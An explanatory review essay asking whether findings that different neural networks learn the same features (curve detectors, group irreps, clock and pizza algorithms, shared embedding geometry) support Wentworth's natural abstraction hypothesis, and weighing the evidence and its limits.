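# Universality of neural network features as a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis

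## What do the two hypotheses say, and how were they connected?

Universality, in research on neural networks, is the idea that networks with different designs and training develop the same internal parts. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed it as one of three speculative claims about how networks work. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), set out the broader natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. He proposed that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, and that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, therefore settle on roughly the same concepts.

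Olah's group looked inside image classifiers and repeatedly found the same features. Wentworth started from physics and information and worked towards minds. If he is right, two networks that learn from the same world should be similar inside, and some alignment researchers have taken the similarities that Olah's group reported as support for natural abstractions. Whether they do support the hypothesis depends on what each claim covers.

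### Features and circuits

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer contains many simple units called neurons, which each compute a number, called an activation, from the activations in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another.

A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks. Olah and colleagues treated each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If the activations form a vector $a$ and the direction is $v$, the feature's value for an image is the weighted sum $v \cdot a$. Often $v$ picks out a single neuron, and the feature's value is then that neuron's activation.

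Their main example is the curve detector. In an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, a family of neurons responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers generated images to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, they got curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves, at the expected angle. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started.

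The rest of their evidence comes from the weights. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights between them, that carries out a computation. The curve detectors' circuit is fairly easy to interpret. They take most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors earlier in the network. The weights from a crude curve detector to a full one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, one weight for each relative position in the image, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. So the full detector fires when many small pieces of curve, each with about the right tangent, line up along a larger curve. Crude detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand to match this description, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. This is good evidence that they understood the circuit in the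 one network they studied.

### The universality claim

The third claim in *Zoom In* is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural photographs will contain Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges of a particular width and angle. Olah and colleagues asked why the agreement should stop at the first layer. If networks share features in several successive layers, it would be natural for those features to connect in the same way too.

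As evidence, they showed that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both appear in the image classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A high-low frequency detector is a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side of its patch of the image and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. They also reported that low-level features recurred in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the Places365 image collection instead of the usual ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

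They rightly called this evidence anecdotal. It covers only a few features from early layers, and all four networks are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. But nobody in the group had expected high-low frequency detectors before finding them, so it is harder to suspect that the researchers saw the feature in each network because they were looking for it.

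*Zoom In* also set a standard of proof. Earlier work had shown that different networks develop highly correlated neurons, but Olah and colleagues thought this was not enough, because importantly different features can also be correlated. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies, for example, will tend to fire on the same photographs because dogs have fur. To establish the claim about features, researchers would have to characterise several features and show that those same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To establish the claim about circuits, they would then have to find matching features over several layers of several models and show that the same weights connect them. *Zoom In* does part of the work on features and leaves the work on circuits for later. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was "likely true", but they left open whether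 low-level vision was the rule or the exception.

If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on one network after another. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a handful of important models and study each from scratch. Olah and colleagues also speculated that universality might extend beyond artificial networks to brains. Neuroscientists believe that biological vision includes curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues thought it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if an artificial network led someone to a feature that biologists then found in animals.

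### Abstraction as information that matters far away

Wentworth starts from the observation that predicting what the rest of a gearbox will do requires only a gear's rotation angle, not the position and velocity of each of its enormous number of atoms. An atom's jiggling disturbs its neighbours, but noise drowns out the disturbance long before it could affect anything across the room.

An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that keeps the information about a system that matters far away and discards the rest. Write $X$ for the full state of the gear and $Y$ for something distant from it. The summary $f(X)$ does its job if

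$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)),$$

that is, if someone who knows the summary could not improve a prediction of $Y$ by learning the remaining details of $X$. What makes the summary look natural, and not just convenient for one purpose, is that the same $f$ works for a great many different choices of $Y$. The angle of the gear is what matters to the next gear, and to the shaft and whatever the shaft drives.

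Wentworth supports part of this with his "telephone theorem", which he described in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The theorem concerns a series of nested shells around an object, where the inside of each shell can affect the outside only through the shell itself. The amount of information about the object can fall but never rise from one shell to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Information survives over long distances only if each further shell passes it on almost perfectly, which does not happen for most information.

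The theorem concerns the world and makes no mention of anyone learning about it. When the host of AXRP, Daniel Filan, asked which agents would use these abstractions, Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet address the question. The step from "the world has compact summaries" to "minds will find them" is where the hypothesis becomes a hypothesis. His division of it into three sub-claims, which *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, lists in full, keeps that step in view:

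- Abstractability: the information about a system that is relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures can be expected to arrive at the same summaries.

Wentworth argues for human-compatibility from how children learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at one soon uses the word correctly. Wentworth roughly estimated on AXRP that there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort images into apples and non-apples, and that a learner that treated them all alike would need around 2^1,000,000 examples to find the right one. Babies must therefore have, or quickly acquire, a strong sense of what sort of thing a word could refer to. Natural abstractions would explain that, but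 so would some peculiarity shared by all human brains, and we can't tell from this argument alone which explanation is right.

If all three sub-claims held, alignment would get easier. People care about trees, windows and other people, and hardly at all about quantum fields. An AI system that represented the concepts people care about would be easier to inspect, and its makers could refer to those representations when specifying what they wanted. In the most hopeful case, called "alignment by default", a network trained only to predict the world would form a simple internal representation of human values, which later training could use. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* is sceptical of that case, and reports that Wentworth himself gave it only a 10 to 20 per cent chance even if such a representation existed.

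### How the two were joined

A link post shared the three claims of *Zoom In* on alignment researchers' forums early on and praised them as concrete and testable. But the 2021 post, written under the mentorship of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, seems to have been the first to connect findings from inside neural networks to Wentworth's hypothesis in any detail. Two of those findings matter most here, and neither comes from comparing one network with another.

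The favourable evidence came from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Some neurons near the end of CLIP respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had found cells of this kind in people, most famously a "Halle Berry neuron". *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* concluded that CLIP supported at least a weak form of the hypothesis. A weak form seems right, because people wrote the captions CLIP learned from, and it could have picked up human concepts from them rather than from the structure of the world.

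In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah drew a slightly different lesson from the same network, CLIP. He said its early layers contain many of the same features as other vision models, and he counted this as further evidence for universality. He said CLIP differs from those models, and resembles people, in having multimodal neurons, which are near the end of the network.

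The unfavourable finding was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. People treat these as separate concepts, so a network that combines them seems to have failed to find the natural abstractions. The 2021 post offered two possible explanations. The network may have too few neurons for all the features it needs and so represent several with one, or the single neuron may be the wrong thing to look at. The first explanation drew on an idea of Olah's that the post called the "valley of confused abstractions". According to this idea, very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat stronger ones use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and models nearer human ability become easy to interpret again.

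*Zoom In* contains a better reply than either. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects only cars, responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. It presumably does this to save neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. They called this superposition. A neuron that responds to both cars and dogs therefore does not prove that the network cannot distinguish them.

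A reader made the explicit link to universality in a comment on the 2021 post, pointing out that interpretability researchers discuss very closely related ideas under the names "universality" and "convergent learning", and linking to the third claim of *Zoom In*. The reader added that researchers had observed the same circuits as well as the same features, and linked to a later article on high-low frequency detectors. The reader did not argue that either idea supports the other.

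Two years later, universality had become part of the definition of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work that they checked with him, split his view into two parts. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is about the right mathematical description of those abstractions. This extended the term "universality" from models and tasks, as Olah had used it, to minds.

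The reviewers judged the evidence from machine learning "more mixed". They listed several findings in favour, including similar circuits in different convolutional networks, correlated neurons, and a tendency for networks to learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes also develop attention heads that carry on a repeated pattern in much the same way. As evidence against, the reviewers cited features that appear in one network but not in similar ones, training runs of the language model BERT that generalise differently, and an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks with the same architecture learned different internal representations.

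### What the broader hypothesis asserts

The review's main contribution is to split the Universality Hypothesis into claims that can be wrong independently of one another. It starts with a background claim, numbered 0, that our universe allows good abstractions at all, which few people would dispute. Four more claims follow.

Claim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, one system may track a gear's position and speed and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. The claim covers a large class of systems that nobody has defined exactly. Chan, Lang and Jenner report Wentworth's guess that the class is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would seem to include both brains and trained networks.

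Claim 1b is that the set of abstractions in use is roughly discrete. Suppose a gear has rotational speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$. A system could in principle track the blend $a\omega + bT$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$, so the possible abstractions form a continuum. According to 1b, real systems track speed and temperature rather than blends of the two, with a little ambiguity. This is the sub-claim closest to what Olah's group meant by a shared feature. Two networks could carry exactly the same information about a gear even if the first had separate directions for speed and temperature and the second had directions for two different blends. That would be compatible with 1a but would count against 1b.

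Claim 1c is about what a system could learn. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but acquires one after very few examples. The claim extends this to all general-purpose systems, so a future AI's concepts would not be fundamentally alien to us, although some might be too big for a human brain. Claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. The part about humans is Wentworth's human-compatibility.

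Claims 2a to 2d make up the Redundant Information Hypothesis. Claim 2a is that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry at once. For example, an observer can work out how fast a gear is rotating from any small patch of it, given the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axis, but the velocity of a single atom is not recorded anywhere else. Claim 2b gives formal definitions of redundant information. Under one of them, information is redundant if it survives many rounds of picking a part of the system and redrawing its state at random, given the state of everything else. Claim 2c is that most information in our universe is not redundant, and claim 2d is that this information is lost because of locality, noise and chaos. Finding the same feature in two networks tests these claims only if someone also checks that the feature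 encodes redundant information.

### Where the claims come apart

Researchers can test the universality claim by comparing two neural networks, without studying people, but the natural abstraction hypothesis covers people, other animals, and minds that nobody has built. Agreement between AlexNet and VGG19 is therefore evidence for convergence only to the extent that two convolutional image classifiers represent a wide variety of architectures. It is evidence for human-compatibility only if the feature they share is also a human concept.

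The early evidence shows that a feature can easily support universality without supporting human-compatibility, or the reverse. High-low frequency detectors appeared in all four of the networks that Olah and colleagues displayed, which supports universality. But the detectors correspond to nothing in everyday thought or language, and they confused the researchers at first, so they don't support human-compatibility as Wentworth defined it. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron supports human-compatibility but not universality, because it represents a strikingly human concept but comes from a single network.

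There are reasons to expect some concepts to cross the gap anyway. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from 2026, treats physical objects as a form of compression. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a few variables such as position and momentum are often enough, so almost any system that models the world, including an animal, should come to use the shorter description. The argument is persuasive for physical objects but weaker for concepts that provide less compression.

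Differences between networks do not necessarily count against the wider hypothesis either. Under 1a, systems learn subsets of a common set of abstractions, so two networks with different features might each have learned a different subset. Two networks might also compute the same summary with different weights, which would contradict the universality claim about circuits but not the claim of convergence.

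## What happened when universality was tested in networks that could be fully reverse-engineered?

Nobody can list every feature an image classifier might learn, so researchers can't check whether two classifiers have learned different parts of one common set. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, avoided this problem by training small networks on group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The hours on a clock form a group when combined by addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group when combined by doing one rearrangement after another. The network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and must output their product $ab$.

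The possible features for this task are already known. One can write each element of a finite group as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Each group has only finitely many basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations, or irreps. Chughtai and colleagues chose groups because they provide a large family of related tasks, and were surprised to find that they could list every solution.

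### The algorithm in three steps

They proposed that the networks compute the product as follows, using some irrep $\rho$:

1. Turn $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$.

If $c$ is the right answer, then $c^{-1}$ undoes $ab$, and the result is the identity matrix. No other matrix in an irrep has a larger trace, so the right answer always gets the top score.

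In addition mod 5, only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so for $a = 2$ and $b = 4$ the sum is 6 and the right answer is 1. The useful irreps here are rotations. At frequency 1, the number $x$ becomes a rotation by $x$ fifths of a full turn, and at frequency 2, by twice that. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so at frequency $k$ the score for a candidate answer $c$ is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/5)$.

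| | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A network that used only frequency 1 and a network that used only frequency 2 would both answer correctly but share no features. A network that used both frequencies would have a wider margin, because the two sets of scores agree only on the right answer.

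### What the networks learned

Chughtai and colleagues first reverse-engineered one network trained on S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects. S5 has six irreps that are useful for the task. The simplest, called sign, assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1 according to whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The standard and standard-sign irreps use four-by-four matrices, two others use five-by-five matrices, and the last uses six-by-six matrices.

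This network had learned the sign and standard irreps. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 7 were used only for sign, 119 only for standard, and 2 never fired. The network did worse than random guessing when the researchers deleted the part of the activations that encoded $\rho(ab)$ for the standard irrep. Deleting what their account treated as noise did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it.

They then trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds for each. A seed sets the random weights from which training starts. One architecture was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a plain network with one hidden layer. The other was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. For every group and both architectures, the irreps that a network had learned accounted on average for more than 93 per cent of the variation in its input and output weights.

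But the networks learned different irreps. In a further 50 runs of the MLP on S5, sign and standard were the most common. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional irreps each appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most runs ended with two irreps and some with more. In the main comparison, all four MLPs learned sign and standard, and two also learned other irreps. Two of the four transformers learned sign and standard, and the other two learned sign and standard-sign. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than MLPs, although they had more parameters. The order in which the networks learned irreps also varied. Sign usually came first on S5, but the networks did not always learn smaller irreps before larger ones.

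Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of the universality claim. In the strong version, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They concluded that their results supported the weak version and counted against the strong one. The first S5 network had revealed only two of the six irreps, so studying it alone would have given a poor idea of what the next network might contain. They still thought that a "periodic table" of features, like the one Olah's group had hoped for, might be possible for real tasks.

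The variation between networks is weaker evidence of arbitrariness for addition mod 113 than for S5. On addition, the four transformers each used three or four of the 56 available frequencies, and only one frequency appeared in more than one network. But because 113 is prime, renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, and the task gives a network no reason to prefer one of them. The S5 results are harder to explain away, because no renaming of the rearrangements turns standard into standard-sign.

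### The dispute over the algorithm

Weak universality requires the networks to share an algorithm, and other researchers soon questioned whether Chughtai and colleagues had identified it correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up for S5 and for rearrangements of six objects, and concluded that the networks used a different mechanism. On their account, the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. For example, one coset in S5 contains every rearrangement that sends object 1 to position 5. A neuron devoted to this coset adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$, and the two cancel when $ab$ belongs to the coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and together they are enough to identify any rearrangement.

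Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not follow any coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. When they replaced the networks' ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value function, which makes them positive, the networks' error fell. The coset account explains this because a coset neuron's role depends only on whether its two inputs cancel, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. Except for the one-dimensional sign irrep, they found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied an irrep's matrices.

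The rest of the 2023 evidence fits both accounts. For example, for the standard irrep, the trace in step 3 equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position, minus one. A network that only counted the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share would therefore produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplied matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. The matrices of the standard irrep permute five evenly spaced vectors, and Wu and colleagues found that each neuron in the networks is built from a pair of these vectors. Such a neuron uses a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

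To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 S5 networks that they trained. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and a similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of them. A failed proof does not show that an explanation is false, but when Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did depart from their explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs. All the networks they examined had neurons of the kind that both earlier groups had described, but they claimed to understand how the neurons combine in only about half of the networks. On this evidence, the features are more clearly universal than the circuits.

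Their account also explains the 2023 puzzle of why networks learn standard more often than standard-sign even though the two have the same dimension. A minimal circuit for standard needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while one for standard-sign needs $10^2 = 100$, which would nearly fill an MLP with 128 hidden neurons. Two of the four 2023 transformers, which had 512 hidden neurons, used standard-sign. This is consistent with the account, but four runs is a very small sample, and Chughtai and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on the choice of irreps when they varied the MLP from 32 to 256 neurons.

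### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Modular addition led to a similar dispute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add mod 59 and described two algorithms, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" adds the two angles, as when a person works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then at the centre whatever the sum. The networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

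The clock has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in its input. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the strength of attention from zero to its normal level. Networks mostly used the pizza when attention was weak and the clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

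These results looked like stronger evidence against universality than those of Chughtai and colleagues, because networks trained on the same data now seemed to differ in their whole method, not just in which irreps they used.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets share only one number below 91. The networks do something similar but less exact. Neurons of each frequency respond to a different range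 of candidate answers that includes the right one, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues call these ranges approximate cosets. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number at which the addition wraps around. The number of frequencies their trained networks learned grew in the same way. They conjectured that one description will cover networks trained on any group, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They have not yet tested the many groups that lie between modular addition and full rearrangement.

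In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether the clock exists in practice. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons that shared a frequency, and examined the shape of each group's activations before the ReLU. In both networks the shape was a flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variation, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The architecture still made some difference, since an MLP that received $a$ and $b$ side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

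Some of the parts also recur widely. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron settles on a single frequency when the task combines addition mod 3 with addition mod 5. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) probably overstates the evidence when it describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had a circular arrangement, although their criterion was strict.

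### Predicting the features before training

All of this work examined networks after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tried to predict what a network would learn. Networks trained on groups typically memorise their training examples within a few hundred steps but begin to answer new ones correctly only tens of thousands of steps later, a pattern called grokking. Jeong and colleagues argue that during this delay the network searches for a particular subspace of its embeddings, the vectors it assigns to the group's elements.

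They calculated this subspace from the multiplication table alone. They proved that only subspaces made up of whole irreps respect the task's symmetries. Together, the chosen irreps must also distinguish every element of the group, which rules out using sign alone. On S5, the smallest qualifying subspaces belong to the two four-dimensional irreps, standard and standard-sign. Each takes up 16 of the 120 available dimensions, and the theory does not determine which one is used.

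When Jeong and colleagues confined networks' embeddings to one of these subspaces, the median step at which the networks generalised fell from 64,050 to 150. When they confined the embeddings to irreps that do not distinguish some of the elements from one another, accuracy stopped near a ceiling they had calculated beforehand, differing from it by an average of 3 per cent over 163 tests. In 20 networks trained without such constraints, the median share of the embeddings' squared length in the predicted subspace rose from 13 per cent to about 90 per cent. All 20 learned the same one of the two candidates, which was the one behind the coset circuit and so presumably standard.

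Most of the apparent conflict with the variation that Chughtai and colleagues found can be reconciled. All eight S5 networks in their main comparison had learned standard, standard-sign or both. Their four MLPs had all learned standard, which agrees with the 20 runs of 2026, where the networks were also MLPs. Some of the transformers had learned standard-sign but not standard. The preference for standard is also easy to change. When Jeong and colleagues started some networks with slightly more of their embeddings in the other subspace, a share of 15 per cent changed the outcome in three runs out of ten, and 18 per cent changed it in all ten. A change of architecture might well have the same effect.

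The prediction is less informative about the extra irreps. Eight of the 20 networks generalised perfectly with only 33 to 58 per cent of their embeddings in the predicted subspace, and the remainder is large enough that it could include the five-dimensional irreps that some of the 2023 networks learned. S5 is also a favourable case. In addition mod 113, every frequency distinguishes all the numbers, so the theory leaves 56 candidates instead of two and doesn't predict which of them a network will learn. The 2023 networks used between 3 and 15 frequencies, although one would have been enough.

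### Levels of description

Two S5 networks often use different irreps, but they draw them from the same list and may well share an overall strategy. McCracken and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement about universality. Researchers seldom said what kind of structure they expected to be universal, or at what level of abstraction, so one group could report a failure and another a success from very similar networks.

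Universality becomes trivial when networks are described too abstractly, since any two networks that add correctly have at least that in common. A shared description is therefore informative only if it rules something out. The approximate remainder theorem does this by predicting how the number of frequencies grows. Jeong and colleagues' account does it more convincingly, because any of the calculated ceilings could have turned out wrong. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network would probably get more help from the list of irreps than from the shared strategy, since the list specifies what to look for, even if not all of it will be there.

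The networks learned different subsets of one finite list, as sub-claims 1a (systems learn subsets of the same abstractions) and 1b (the set of abstractions is roughly discrete) of the natural abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect. The neurons fit 1b particularly well, since each active neuron in the first S5 network encoded either the sign or the standard representation, and none encoded a blend of the two.

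However, the list of features in this case is the irreps of S5, which follow exactly from its multiplication table. No comparable theorem lists the features of a street or a forest. Wentworth's argument for compact summaries also relies on noise and distance, but a multiplication table has neither, and every entry in it matters. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that their subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. Even on group tasks, the subspace they calculate is no better than a random one of the same size if the elements first pass through an ordinary encoder.

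These networks give little support to human-compatibility either. People do not add hours by summing cosines, and Chughtai and colleagues took the algorithm they reported as evidence that the functions natural to humans and to networks are "fundamentally different". Mathematicians did discover irreps more than a century before anyone found them in a neural network. That is a striking convergence, but irreps are hardly the everyday concepts that human-compatibility is about.

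## Do large networks converge on the same features and circuits?

Researchers have no list of a large network's possible features comparable to the irreps of a group, so they compare the geometry, features and circuits of different networks. Two networks share geometry if they place the same inputs close together. They share features if they track the same individual properties of the input. They share circuits if they also connect those features in the same way to reach an answer. Most reports of "convergence" concern geometry, which is the easiest of the three to measure and the weakest form of similarity.

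### Shared geometry

A network represents each input internally as a list of activations. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. Comparing the lists number by number is pointless, because they may have different lengths and the tenth number in one has no particular connection to the tenth in the other.

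Suppose, for simplicity, that two networks each represent a picture by a single number. Network A puts a dog at 0, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3, a car at 10 and a lorry at 12. Network B puts the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the wolf at 3, the car at 50 and the lorry at 90. For each picture, we find its two nearest neighbours in each network and count how many the networks have in common.

| Picture | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | In common |
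|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Car | lorry, cat | lorry, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Lorry | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The score is the average overlap, which is 0.8. It is high even though the distances are very different, because the measure depends only on which inputs are neighbours. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance between unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here.

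Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) began the current debate with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which they applied this measure to many networks. They proposed that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same world, so a network that learns well from either should represent that world. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. Their proposal is close to the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns a whole model of the world rather than separate concepts.

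"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models, grouped by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could handle. For each of 1,000 photographs of places, it found the ten other photographs that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much these sets overlapped between models. Models that handled more tasks had more neighbours in common, while the weak models varied more. Many of the 78 had trained on synthetic images, so some of the weak models may have been unusual because of their training data.

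The second test compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model. They computed how much the two models' neighbourhoods overlapped for every pair of layers and kept the highest value. This overlap increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

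But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Captions that omit most of a picture probably account for some of it, since alignment rose when they used longer captions.

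In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the trend came from the way researchers measured it. They identified two problems. First, measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows as the networks get wider. Second, keeping the best score from all pairs of layers gives deeper networks more chances to match by chance. Since more capable networks also tend to be wider and deeper, both problems could create a trend where none exists.

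Their correction was to shuffle the data so that each picture had the wrong caption, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. A raw score $s$ then becomes

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, for instance, becomes 0.20.

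Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other global measures behaved similarly. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but evidence of agreement on the exact distances between close neighbours disappeared. Networks increasingly place the lorry among the car's neighbours, but not at the same distance. Gröger and colleagues called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and follows from it.

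The correction also fits the original results. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, and their trend became clearer as they looked at fewer neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis predicts the strictest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from one of the weaker criteria.

Networks that work in a single medium seem to share more geometry. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without any passage that both models have processed. It trains the translator so that the translated vectors are indistinguishable from the second model's real vectors, return to the originals when translated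 back, and keep the same similarities to one another.

"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" translated text vectors from one embedding model's space into another's and tested whether each translated vector was closest to the right passage among 8,192 candidates. When the two models were built on different base networks, the match was correct in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Models built on the same kind of base network were almost compatible before any translation, so their perfect scores mean little. The cosine similarities of up to 0.92 are also less impressive than they look, because a baseline that almost never found the right passage reached 0.85.

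Such translation would hardly be possible unless the two clouds of vectors had similar overall shapes. This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who compared vision with language. Jha and colleagues claim convergence only for networks with the same objective and medium, and their method did much worse outside those limits. The accuracy of translation between different base networks fell to 1 to 60 per cent on medical records, and ranged from 0 to 72 per cent when one model was CLIP.

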